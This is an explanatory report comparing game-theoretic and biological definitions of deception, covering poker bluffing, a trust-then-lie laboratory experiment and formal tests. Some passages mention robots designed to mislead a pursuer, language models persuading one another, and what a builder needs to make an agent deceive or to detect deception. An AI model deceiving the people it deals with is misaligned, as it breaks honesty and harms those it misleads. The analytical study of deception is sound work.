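# Competing definitions of deception: manipulated beliefs in game theory and false signals that benefit the sender

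## Two definitions and the terms they use

In everyday speech, deception means getting someone to believe or act on something false. A standard example is a poker player who bets high on a weak hand, hoping the opponent will fold. Another is a grasshopper coloured like moss that a hungry bird passes over, although the grasshopper planned nothing. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all defined deception, and they disagree about whether both cases count. Of two short definitions, one from economics and one from the evolutionary study of nonverbal behaviour, only one includes the grasshopper.

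### Where the definitions come from

The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel work in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Their paper *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005) defines deception as a process in which someone picks actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them". This report calls this the belief-manipulation definition.

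They illustrate this with a Grimm fairy tale. A mother goat tells her seven kids that they will know the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The kids turn the wolf away twice, each time telling him which test he failed. On the third visit his voice is soft and his paw is white, so they open the door. A soft voice and a white paw are usually good evidence of a mother goat, but the kids mistakenly keep trusting that evidence after telling the wolf what to fake. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake with what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of judging people by their behaviour while underrating the situation that produced it. The published version of the theory, *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), keeps that connection and applies it to bargaining.

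In a 1988 article in a journal of nonverbal behaviour, Bond and Robinson treat deception as a product of natural selection and discuss plants, fireflies, octopuses, chimpanzees and humans. Arkin quotes their definition of deception, "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", as a working definition in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*. This false-communication definition does not refer to belief, inference or choice.

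*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper about language models that try to persuade one another, drops the words "tends to" when it restates the definition as false communication that benefits the communicator. Under the original wording, moss colouring is deceptive because it usually saves grasshoppers. Without "tends to", one would have to check whether the colouring benefited each grasshopper.

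In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), the roboticists Wagner and Arkin compared the definitions. They wanted a robot that could hide from a pursuer by misleading it. They began with two older definitions, both of which make deception deliberate, and then quoted the later wording of Ettinger and Jehiel's definition, in which the deceiver picks actions that will "manipulate beliefs so as to take advantage of the erroneous inferences". They granted that this definition had clear ties to game theory but objected that it left out many of the "passive, unintentional examples of deception found in biology". They adopted Bond and Robinson's definition because it covers conscious and unconscious, intentional and unintentional deception.

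Covering more cases is a good reason to choose a definition for a study that ranges from insects to robots, but it does not show that Ettinger and Jehiel are wrong about the poker players or investment bankers they had in mind.

Wagner and Arkin then derived five steps from the false-communication definition. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the other party receives it, interprets it, and acts differently as a result. Wagner and Arkin applied all five steps to the grasshopper. Its biological processes produce the colour, the colour reaches the predator's eye, the predator concludes that there is no grasshopper there, and it does not attack. "Selects" describes producing pigment only loosely, and none of the steps includes the benefit to the communicator, which is half of Bond and Robinson's definition.

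Both definitions depart from the traditional one, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Under that definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb here, so someone who fails to cause the false belief has only attempted to deceive.

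The intention requirement excludes cases that the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", would count as deception. Under that definition, a white object that looks red under red light would be a deceiver, and so would a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that deceiving can be inadvertent. Many others do not, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention.

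Ettinger and Jehiel keep purpose in their definition and add the receiver's faulty inference and the sender's exploitation of it. They contrast their view with the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to create a belief that the communicator thinks untrue. They write that Vrij emphasizes the lie, whereas they emphasize the reasoning that allows the false belief to form. Bond and Robinson replace purpose with benefit to the sender.

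Behavioural scientists call the two sides of this split functional deception, in which a signal misleads the actions of others, and intentional deception, in which the deceiver acts on beliefs and desires (*Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace*, 2020).

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes its definition from work on animal communication and uses benefit to the sender in place of intention for a practical reason. An untrue signal that doesn't benefit the sender looks like an error, and the benefit condition excludes errors. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, adds that the interesting thing to explain is communication that systematically misleads receivers. A signal that benefits its sender has a reason to recur, unlike a slip of the tongue.

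### The parts of a signalling game

Comparing the definitions precisely requires a model of communication. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) uses a simple one from game theory, with two parties, a sender and a receiver. Chance determines the state, which is the fact the receiver is uncertain about, such as whether a poker hand is weak or whether there is a grasshopper on the moss. The sender knows the state and produces a signal, which can be anything the receiver can observe and respond to, including words, bets, body colours and footprints. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and then acts. Each party has a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that party. In poker the payoff is money, and in biology it is survival and offspring.

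The receiver's probabilities for the states before the signal are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Suppose the poker player has a strong hand 40% of the time, and bets high on every strong hand and on a quarter of the weak ones. In 100 deals that makes 40 high bets on strong hands and 15 on weak ones. An opponent who sees a high bet and knows these habits should reason:

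$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{high bet}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

Suppose the hand is in fact weak. The bet is then a misleading signal, because it has lowered the opponent's probability for the true state from 60% to 27%. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* proposes to measure such changes by the logarithm of the receiver's probability for the true state, which here drops from about −0.51 to −1.30. The opponent has still made no mistake, because 73% was the correct probability of a strong hand given what the opponent could see.

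A second opponent thinks that the player bets high on only one weak hand in twenty. The same arithmetic now gives a 93% chance (40 out of 43) that the hand is strong. This inference is wrong, and it is further from the truth when the hand is weak. When the hand is strong, though, it is closer to the truth than the correct inference was. A worse belief and bad reasoning can each occur without the other.

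An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Sobel's version also requires the receiver's beliefs to follow from the sender's actual strategy, by Bayes' rule where it applies. The 73% opponent could be part of such an equilibrium, but the 93% opponent could not. Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that nobody can deceive a standard, fully rational player, because such a player understands the other side's strategy perfectly. To allow for deception, they define a different equilibrium in which some players know only how others behave on average.

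Sobel uses a different test and reaches the opposite conclusion. For Sobel, a signal is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available signal would have. By this test, a sender can deceive even a receiver whose reasoning is flawless. The test depends on a baseline against which to compare the receiver's belief. In the poker example, the high bet misleads whether the baseline is the prior or the low bet, which would have revealed the weak hand for certain. But suppose a signal raises the receiver's probability for the truth from 60% to 70%, when another signal would have raised it to 100%. The first signal is deceptive if the baseline is the other signal, but not if it is the prior.

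### Lying and deceiving

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. Sobel judges it by the accepted meaning of the words, regardless of its effect on the listener. If an exam is marked out of 50, "The score is at least 40" is a lie if the speaker knows that the score is 35. If the score is 45, the statement is true, though not the whole truth. The traditional philosophical definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement, but a statement can still be a lie under that definition if nobody believes it.

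It is therefore possible to deceive without lying and to lie without deceiving, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with Valentino the night before. If John believes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived John without lying. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, but his interrogators formed a true belief about where to look.

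A poker player who bets high and a grasshopper with a green body make no statement, so neither lies. This is a problem for Bond and Robinson's definition, which requires a *false* communication, because a signal without an accepted meaning cannot be false in the way a sentence can. Wagner and Arkin avoid the problem by treating the grasshopper's colour and shape as a communication that rock and moss are present. Whether that communication is false then depends on what predators take the colour to indicate, so "misleading" is the safer word for such signals.

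### Five questions

Five questions pull the definitions apart, and they apply equally well to an animal, a card player or a machine.

| Question | Traditional definition | Belief-manipulation definition | False-communication definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the signal false or misleading? | Misleading, though it may be literally true | Misleading, though it may be literally true | Required |
| Does the receiver end with a worse belief? | Required: a false belief | Required, by way of a wrong inference | Not required in each instance |
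| Does the receiver reason wrongly? | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Does the sender gain? | Not required | The sender must be trying to | Required as a tendency |
| Did someone choose the signal for its effect? | Required | Required | Not required |

In game theory, a player chooses a strategy if it is the best available given the player's beliefs and payoffs. This does not require a conscious plan, and a computer program can do it. The belief-manipulation definition therefore assumes less about the deceiver's mind than the traditional one does, but it assumes more about the receiver's, because it is the only one of the three that requires the victim to have reasoned badly.

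The grasshopper's colour misleads the bird and tends to benefit the grasshopper, so it meets Bond and Robinson's definition. It fails the last question of the belief-manipulation definition because nobody chose the colour for its effect. It may well fail the third too, because if nearly every mossy patch is only moss, a bird that flies on is making the right choice given the odds. The second question is also open to dispute. Wagner and Arkin say the predator falsely concludes that no grasshopper is there. But a bird that never notices the grasshopper lacks a true belief rather than holding a false one, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them.

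The poker player chose the bet for its effect on the opponent and hopes to gain by it, and the bet misleads when the hand is weak. If such bets pay over many hands, Bond and Robinson's definition covers them whatever the opponent is thinking. Whether Ettinger and Jehiel's definition covers them depends on what the opponent believes about the player's habits. An opponent who arrives at 93% has made an error that the player can exploit, but one who arrives at 73% has made no error.

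## An adviser who builds trust and then lies

In standard game theory, every poker opponent is like the one who arrives at 73%, who can be unlucky but cannot misjudge the odds. In *Deceived while Rational?*, the economist Crawford (2019) applies this assumption to two sides who want opposite things and whose messages don't directly affect their payoffs. If the sender's message carried information, the receiver would use it to do better and leave the sender worse off, so the sender would switch to a message that carried none. In equilibrium, then, the message is uninformative and the receiver ignores it. Yet in 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford asks why anyone would fall for an easily faked message from an enemy.

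Unlike Sobel, Ettinger and Jehiel require a mistake by the receiver, so they needed a different kind of receiver.

### A receiver who knows only averages

Their receiver has correct information, but not enough of it. They sort the situations in which the other player acts into groups, which they call analogy classes. The receiver knows how the other player behaves on average across a class and expects that average behaviour in every situation within it. If situation $x$ occurs with probability $P(x)$ and the other player's behaviour there is $\sigma(x)$, the receiver's expectation throughout class $\alpha$ is

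$$\beta(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \alpha} P(x)\,\sigma(x)}{\sum_{x \in \alpha} P(x)}$$

Common situations therefore dominate the receiver's expectation, which the receiver also applies to rare ones. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, all players play as well as they can given such expectations, and the averages are accurate. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) describes this equilibrium as the end point of learning. Newcomers receive summary statistics about earlier players, play once, and add their own behaviour to the record, until the statistics stop changing.

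Deception also requires several types of sender and a receiver who keeps a separate average for each type. A receiver who lumped the types together would learn nothing about the sender's type from the sender's behaviour, and so could not draw a wrong conclusion about it. In one of Ettinger and Jehiel's bargaining games, a player who ignores types earns 29, compared with about 14 for a player who distinguishes them.

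Ettinger and Jehiel represent the fundamental attribution error as keeping averages by person but not by situation. They cite a 1977 quiz study by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues, in which some participants wrote hard questions and others tried to answer them. The answerers consistently rated themselves below the questioners, even though the questioners had drawn on whatever obscure facts they happened to know. The answerers attributed the difference to ability when it was largely due to the situation.

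Ettinger and Jehiel's simplest example of deception starts from the popular belief that someone who looks you in the eye is probably not a liar. Suppose a proportion $p$ of people are not manipulative and slightly enjoy eye contact. Everyone else is manipulative and slightly dislikes it. A share $s$ of encounters are strategic, meaning the receiver can grant a favour but will do so only for someone who seems trustworthy enough. In the other encounters nothing is at stake, so manipulative people look away. In strategic encounters they put up with the discomfort to get the favour, so everybody makes eye contact.

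The receiver knows that the encounter is strategic but has learned only overall averages. Non-manipulative people always make eye contact, and manipulative people make it in a share $s$ of their encounters. After eye contact, Bayes' rule gives the receiver this probability that the other person is not manipulative:

$$\frac{p}{p + s(1-p)}$$

Let $p$ be 0.6, and let the receiver grant the favour only at a probability of 0.8 or more. If a quarter of encounters are strategic, eye contact raises the probability to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the trick works. If half are strategic and every manipulative person tries the trick, the probability is only 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the trick fails. It starts to fail when more than three encounters in eight are strategic. The correct probability is 0.6 throughout, because eye contact reveals nothing when everybody makes it. Manipulative people benefit from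 looking away in encounters that don't matter, because this keeps eye contact looking like good evidence.

A belief can also end up much further from the truth than this. In a second model, an employee works or shirks on a trial day, and the employer then decides whether to supervise the employee closely for the next two days. On those days, everyone works if supervised and shirks if not. Two thirds of employees are naive and don't see that the trial day affects the employer's choice. They shirk on it, end up under supervision, and work for two days. The strategic third work on the trial day, escape supervision, and shirk for two days. An employer who knows only the averages, two days of work in three for naive employees and one in three for strategic ones, becomes 80% confident that an employee who works on the trial day is naive. The correct probability is zero, since only strategic employees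 work on that day.

The employer also misjudges the naive employees. When they shirk, the employer's estimate of the probability that they are naive falls from two thirds to one half. Jehiel points out, for a similar model, that this cannot happen in standard models of reputation, where evidence does not on average move a rational observer away from a person's true type. Ettinger and Jehiel compare the strategic employee to a swindler who begins by being more honest than honest people.

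The 2010 version of the theory applies the idea to the sale of a house. The seller admits to small faults in the heating system, which makes the seller seem honest. The buyer then more readily believes a more important claim, that another buyer is waiting. The admission does the seller little harm, and it can be true.

### The twenty-period experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested the theory in a Paris laboratory, mostly with undergraduates. They modeled the game on a wartime operation in which German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate reports over the captured transmitters. The Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false report could do real damage. The operation did not quite succeed, because the network's leader got a warning out.

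The laboratory game had twenty periods, and each receiver faced the same sender throughout. In each period the computer drew a state, 0 or 1, with equal chances. The sender saw the state and sent a message, which could be false. The receiver saw only the message and chose a number $a$ between 0 and 1, in effect a probability that the state was 1. The receiver then learned the state $x$, and so learned whether the message had been true. The payoffs were

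$$\text{receiver: } w\,(1-(a-x)^2) \qquad \text{human sender: } w\,(a-x)^2$$

Receivers did best by choosing the probability they really believed, and whatever they lost by being wrong went to the sender. The weight $w$ was 1 in every period except the fifth, when it was 5.

In each baseline session, two of the ten senders were machines that sent only true messages, and the other eight were people. The software gave each human sender a stock of 9, 10 or 11 false messages to use up over the game, so human senders lied about half the time. Receivers knew the proportion of machines and how often human senders lied, but they did not know that human senders gained from receivers' errors. Ettinger and Jehiel were interested in the tactic of telling the truth in the first four periods and lying in the fifth.

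Consider a receiver who assumes that human senders are equally likely to lie or tell the truth in every period. The probability of facing a machine starts at 0.2. A human sender produces $k$ true messages in a row with probability $(1/2)^k$, so after $k$ truths the probability of a machine is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/2)^k}$$

The receiver's probability that the sender always tells the truth rises to 0.33 after one truth, 0.5 after two, 0.67 after three and 0.8 after four. In the fifth period the receiver therefore expects a lie with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and puts 90% on whatever the message states. If the message is false, the sender earns 5 × 0.9², or 4.05. A sender already caught lying can expect only 1.25 in that period, because the receiver then chooses 0.5. Four truths earn about 0.36 in total, while a lie in the first period leads to about 1.11 over the same four periods.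 Building trust therefore loses the sender about 0.75 over the first four periods and gains 2.80 in the fifth.

Fully rational receivers would limit the tactic. If every human sender used it, a fifth message after four truths would be false 80% of the time, and receivers would bet against it. The tactic would then earn 0.2 over five periods, while a sender who lied at once would earn 3. In the standard equilibrium, about 15% of human senders use the tactic, and every strategy that senders use earns the same. The share can never exceed 25%, the ratio of machines to human senders, because receivers would then think the fifth message more likely to be false than true.

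In the experiment, 27.5% of human senders used the tactic. They earned an average of 362 points over the first five periods (the experimenters multiplied payoffs by 100), while senders who lied earlier earned 297. Out of every 100 senders, 20 were machines and about 22 were people who told four truths and then lied, so a fifth message after four truths was about as likely to be false as true. But receivers on average put the chance of a lie at about 28%, almost the same as in the period before.

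The average combines two kinds of receiver. In 125 cases, a receiver had seen four messages, all true. In 59% of these, the receiver's trust in the sender kept growing through the fifth period. In 24%, trust grew until the fourth period and fell in the fifth. The trusting receivers earned 627 points over five periods, and the cautious ones 701. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would have earned 675, more than the trusting receivers did.

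A receiver might turn cautious in the fifth period just because more is at stake, whatever they believe about the sender. Ettinger and Jehiel therefore ran four more sessions in which they paid receivers to estimate the probability that the sender was a machine. The trusting receivers' estimates rose steadily, with no break at the fifth period. The cautious receivers' estimates dipped slightly before the fifth message and jumped if it proved true. Both groups' choices matched what they believed about the sender. The estimates are important for a definition of deception based on erroneous inferences, because behaviour alone would only have suggested the error.

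### Three quarters coarse

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results by supposing that a quarter of players are rational and three quarters are coarse. A coarse receiver makes the calculation that ends at 0.8. A coarse sender doesn't see that messages affect trust, and so lies at random. In one game out of 32, this sender will tell four truths and then a lie by chance. If a share $r$ of senders use that sequence on purpose, then $r + (1-r)/32 = 0.275$, so $r$ is about 0.25.

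They chose that quarter to fit the senders' behaviour, so that behaviour can't test the model. The receivers' behaviour is a better test, and the cautious group made up 24% of them. The model predicts a payoff of 371 points for the tactic, close to the 362 observed. It is less accurate for senders who lied early, who earned 297 points against a predicted 235, apparently because receivers who had caught a lie tried to outguess the sender when they should have settled on 0.5. If a quarter of players are rational, the correct probability that the sender is a machine after four truths is about 0.46, and the fifth message is no more informative than a coin toss.

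Ettinger and Jehiel also varied the rules. The points below are for the first five periods. For the sessions with no quota of lies, they come from the last two rounds.

| Sessions | Human senders using the tactic | Share in the standard equilibrium | Points from the tactic | Points from other play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.5% | 15% | 362 | 297 |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 25% | 7.5% | 355 | 297 |
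| Fifth period has weight 10 | 19% | 18% | 675 | 403 |
| No quota of lies | 28% | 15% | 336 | 280 |
| Receivers know the senders' interests | 21% | 15% | 317 | 290 |
| Play stops after the fifth period | 5% | 15% | 353 | 316 |

If everyone were rational, halving the number of machines should have halved the use of the tactic, but its use barely changed. The results are less clear in the sessions with a weight of 10, where the share of senders using the tactic is about what the standard equilibrium requires, but the equilibrium cannot explain the large difference in earnings. The published version, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), puts the tactic's frequency at roughly 25% across several variants.

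Neither theory can explain the last row. In the standard equilibrium, the fifteen periods after the fifth don't affect play in the first five. If a quarter of players are rational, the coarse-reasoning model predicts that rational senders will use the tactic in the short game too. Only 5% of senders in that game used it, not far above the 3% expected from random lying. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a decisive period may stand out more when it is also the last one, so that senders no longer expect receivers to reason naively, but they acknowledge that they have no good explanation.

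Experience also weakens the effect. In the baseline, 18% of receivers who had never met a sender using the tactic were cautious in the fifth period, compared with 36% of those who had. When receivers knew that human senders profited from their mistakes, senders using the tactic earned 386 points in the first two rounds and 285 in the last three, when other senders earned 298. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that real markets and institutions have a steady supply of novices. That seems right for house buyers, who buy rarely, but less so for an intelligence service.

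A more basic worry about the design is that the experimenters told receivers that human senders lie half the time, which is the average the theory says victims rely on. Even without the quota, receivers were given the overall lie rate from earlier rounds. The experiment therefore shows how people use an average they are given, but not whether they would reduce their own experience to the same average. Jehiel describes some evidence on this from an earlier experiment with Steffen Huck and others, in which participants played two different games. Some of them saw raw records of past play, and when the records were hard to process, they sometimes fell back on averages across both games. Jehiel and Weber (2025) address the question in theory, with players who sort games into a fixed number of classes to predict opponents with the least error. In some settings, several ways of sorting can each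 sustain themselves, so people with the same experience could end up with different blind spots.

### Victims who cannot represent the deceiver

A coarse receiver could in principle keep better records and notice what happens in fifth periods. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulate victims who have no such remedy, because they cannot represent an agent like the deceiver. In these simulations, agents differ in how deeply they reason about others. Agents at the lowest level, below level 0, do not model other agents. A level-0 agent assumes that others are at the lowest level, and a level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0. No agent can represent another that reasons as deeply as it does, or more deeply.

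In the main example, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money with a receiver in each of twelve rounds. If the receiver rejects an offer, both get nothing for that round. The level-0 receiver considers two kinds of sender. Bargaining senders start low and improve their offers after a rejection, up to a limit, so the receiver gains by rejecting their early offers. Random senders ignore rejections, so the receiver does best by accepting whatever they offer.

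A level-1 sender takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts the offers sharply, which does not undermine the receiver's conclusion because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. The sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's preferences. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but the possibilities it considers do not include the true one.

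Alon and colleagues use this set-up to define a deceptive policy formally. The policy must be worth at least as much to the deceiver as any alternative. For some stretch of rounds, the victim must consider some false type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type. And the false belief must lead the victim to misjudge the value of its own actions, to the deceiver's advantage. They measure this misjudgment by comparing the reward the victim receives with the reward it expected. These conditions are close to the belief-manipulation definition and add a way to measure each part.

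Their remedy is the aleph-IPOMDP, which adds an alarm to a standard model of agents that reason about one another (the interactive partially observable Markov decision process). The victim checks whether the other side's behaviour and its own rewards fit what it expected. If they do not, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to continue even when that lowers its own reward. The victim can therefore detect that something is wrong without understanding the trick, and the threat of refusal deters the deceiver. In the simulations, the alarm led to more equal outcomes. Alon and colleagues concede that a deceiver who can model the alarm will plan around it, though it will be less able to exploit the victim. An alarm that is too sensitive will also go off when there is no deception.

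### How the two definitions apply

The belief-manipulation definition fits a sender who deliberately tells a trusting receiver four truths and then lies. The sender chooses the messages to produce a wrong inference, the receiver makes that inference, and the sender profits from it. All five messages, including the true ones, are part of the deception. Against a cautious receiver, the same messages are only an attempt at deception, because the receiver makes no error to exploit. The definition also excludes senders who lie at random and happen to produce the same sequence. If three quarters of senders are coarse, they account for about one in twelve of those who appeared to use the tactic in the baseline. In the sessions that stopped after the fifth period, coarse senders could account for most of those who appeared to use it.

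Under the false-communication definition, the fifth message is the deception, because it is false by the accepted meaning of the words and false messages of this kind tend to benefit the sender. The accidental cases count too. The four true messages and the house seller's admission about the heating don't count, although they make the later lie work. Whether the lie "tends to benefit" the sender depends on what it is compared with. Once receivers knew the senders' interests and had some experience, waiting until the fifth period to lie no longer earned senders more than other strategies did.

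To build an agent that deceives in Ettinger and Jehiel's sense, the builder needs a model of the victim's errors as well as the rules and payoffs. The model must include how common the errors are, because in Ettinger and Jehiel's game rational senders give up the tactic when too many receivers are rational. A builder who wants to protect a receiver can start from the same model of errors. For the twenty-period game, that would mean recording how often senders lie when the stakes are high, separately from how often they lie overall.

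Someone judging an agent by this definition has to establish what the receiver believed, what the receiver should have believed on the available evidence, and that the agent acted to profit from the difference. The messages alone are not enough to establish this, so Ettinger and Jehiel had to ask receivers for their beliefs and work out the correct beliefs from the behaviour of all the senders. Judging by Bond and Robinson's definition requires only the messages, the true states and the payoffs, over enough rounds to show a tendency.

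## A bluff that a rational receiver expects

A poker player who knows exactly how often an opponent bluffs can still fold the better hand. Sobel counts such a bluff as deception, but Ettinger and Jehiel do not. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, agree with Ettinger and Jehiel, because they define deception as causing and exploiting false beliefs and think such beliefs cannot occur in an ordinary equilibrium.

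### Lies, deception, damage and bluffs

Sobel's definitions follow the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished a speaker's words from how the audience interprets them and from their consequences. Lying depends only on the words and their accepted meaning, while deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe.

To test for deception, let $\mu(\theta \mid m)$ be the receiver's probability for state $\theta$ after message $m$. If $\theta$ is the true state, $m$ is deceptive when the sender could have sent another message $n$, one that leaves the truth some probability, such that

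$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1, \quad \rho(\theta) = 0$$

The receiver's beliefs after $m$ are a mixture of the beliefs $n$ would have produced and a belief $\rho$ that rules out the truth. With two states, this means that $n$ would have left the receiver more confident of the truth. With three or more, it means that $m$, compared with $n$, lowers the odds of the truth against at least one other state and raises them against none.

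Under this test, the sender is responsible only for beliefs they could have improved. If there are finitely many messages, at least one is not deceptive. Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline partly because it does not guarantee this.

Damage and bluffing concern payoffs. A message damages the receiver if another message would have led to an action that paid the receiver more in the true state. Sobel calls a message or action a charade if the sender would not choose it if the receiver knew the truth. A bluff is a charade that deceives, but not all charades do. In a standard economic model, able students take a costly degree only to prove their ability to employers. The degree is a charade because they wouldn't take it if employers already knew their ability, but employers who look at it draw the right conclusion.

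### A bet the size of the pot

Suppose a sender's hand is strong or weak with equal chance. With a strong hand the sender always sends B, a high bet. With a weak hand the sender sends B half the time and otherwise sends A, a check, which means declining to bet. After B, the receiver should reason:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid B) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

When a sender with a weak hand bets, the receiver assigns a probability of 1/3 to the hand being weak. A check would have raised that probability to 1. The bet is therefore deceptive by Sobel's test, with $p = 1/3$ and all of $\rho$ on "strong", even though the receiver has reasoned correctly throughout.

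Poker theorists have found payoffs that make this an equilibrium. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes the clairvoyance game, in which one player knows whether their hand will win and the other doesn't. The pot is 1, the informed player may bet up to an amount $n$, and the other may call or fold. According to a proof in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022), the informed player in equilibrium always bets $n$ when their hand will win and bets $n$ with probability $n/(1+n)$ when it will lose. If the largest bet equals the pot, that probability is one half.

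The receiver wins 2 (the pot and the bet) by calling a bluff and loses 1 by calling a strong hand. When the probability of a strong hand is 2/3, calling and folding pay the same on average. The table gives the sender's average winnings when the receiver knows the sender's habits and plays well against them.

| Share of weak hands that the sender bets | Correct probability of a strong hand after a bet | Receiver's best reply | Sender's average winnings |
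|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Fold | 0.50 |
| Half | 2/3 | Either | 0.75 |
| All | 1/2 | Call | 0.50 |

In equilibrium, a single bluff gains nothing on average. The receiver calls half the time, so a bluffer wins the pot of 1 half the time and loses the bet of 1 the other half. Checking with a losing hand also earns zero. Bluffing is profitable overall because it leads the receiver to call some of the bets made with strong hands.

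The same proportion appears in John von Neumann's model of poker, in which each player's card is a random number between 0 and 1. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) explains that if each player antes one dollar and the bet is two dollars, the first player should bet with a card above 7/9 or below 1/9. One bet in three is then a bluff, made with the worst cards.

By Sobel's definitions, betting on the weak hand is a bluff, because a receiver who knew the hand would call and the sender would lose 1. It is not a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning. On average it doesn't hurt the receiver either, who gets 0 by folding and 2 by calling, for the same average of 1 that a check would have given. (Sobel's definition of damage does not strictly fit poker. It assumes that a message affects the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's own action, and a bet also raises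 the stakes.)

All four of Sobel's terms apply in an auditing game he takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász. A sender reports that a state is high or low and earns more from a high report, but pays a penalty if an audit shows the report is false. The receiver tries to match an action to the state and can pay for an audit. In equilibrium, senders tell the truth when the state is high and sometimes report "high" when it is low. The false report is a lie, and it deceives and damages a receiver who doesn't audit. The sender would not make it to someone who already knew the state.

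### Wrong about the hand, or wrong about the player

Sobel also analyses a two-round game by Ettinger and Jehiel in which the figure of 2/3 is a mistake. Half of first players always choose a move called U. The other half are rational, and choose U in the first round and D in the second. The opponent knows only that rational players choose U half the time on average. After seeing U in the first round, the opponent therefore calculates a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, that the first player always chooses U. The correct probability is 1/2, because both types start with U. The opponent prepares for another U, so a rational player earns 7 by switching to D, but would have earned nothing if the opponent had prepared for D.

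The arithmetic is the same as in the poker example. But in poker, senders with weak hands bet half the time in the situation the receiver faces, while in Ettinger and Jehiel's game "half the time" is an average over two different rounds. The poker receiver is wrong only about the hand, but Ettinger and Jehiel's victim is also wrong about how the other player behaves. Both are victims of deception under Sobel's test, but only the second is under Ettinger and Jehiel's.

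Distinguishing the two cases is useful in practice because better records of past play would protect the victim in Ettinger and Jehiel's game but wouldn't help the poker player. The drawback of their definition is that a poker bluff, perhaps the most familiar example of deception, no longer counts as deception once the players become skilled.

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, reply to Sobel with a third definition, under which a sender deceives by departing from the message that the equilibrium prescribes and so giving the receiver a different belief than that message would have produced. Since no sender departs from the prescribed message in equilibrium, no deception occurs there. The important factor is how much a sender would mind departing from it.

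Their opening example shows how far this is from Sobel's view. The state is high with probability 1/3 and low otherwise. The receiver takes an action only if it believes the high state is at least as likely as the low one, and the sender always wants the receiver to take it.

- If deceiving costs the sender nothing, the receiver believes no message and never acts.
- If it costs as much as the change in the receiver's belief, honesty can last. A false report of "high" gains the sender 1 and costs 1. The receiver acts a third of the time.
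- If the cost is unlimited, the receiver can trust the sender to keep to any pattern of messages. The best pattern for the sender is to report "high" whenever the state is high and half the time when it is low. The receiver then puts exactly 1/2 on "high" and acts, which happens two thirds of the time.

The last pattern is the poker bluff with a different prior. In a third of encounters the sender reports "high" in a low state, which is deceptive by Sobel's test. Under Eilat and Neeman's definition there is no deception, and the sender can behave this way precisely because the penalty for deceiving is unbearably high. They argue that the standard must be the receiver's expectations, because a receiver who doesn't believe the sender cannot be deceived. Sobel accepts that premise, so it doesn't settle the dispute, and the receiver in the poker example does respond to the bet.

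Crawford (2003) studies the D-Day feint in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, and his model bears on whether rational players can be fooled. Some players in the model are fully rational, and others follow simple rules. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe what they hear. The other rule-followers choose the best response to one of these players, or to someone who does that, and so on for a few steps. When rational players are common on both sides, messages make no difference to the outcome. When they are rare, a rational sender picks whichever message fools the most common kind of simple receiver.

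Crawford writes that in some of these cases rational players exploit the others "but are not themselves fooled". But in the later lecture, Crawford says that rational receivers may allow themselves to be "deceived", and puts the word in quotation marks. I think the two remarks are consistent.

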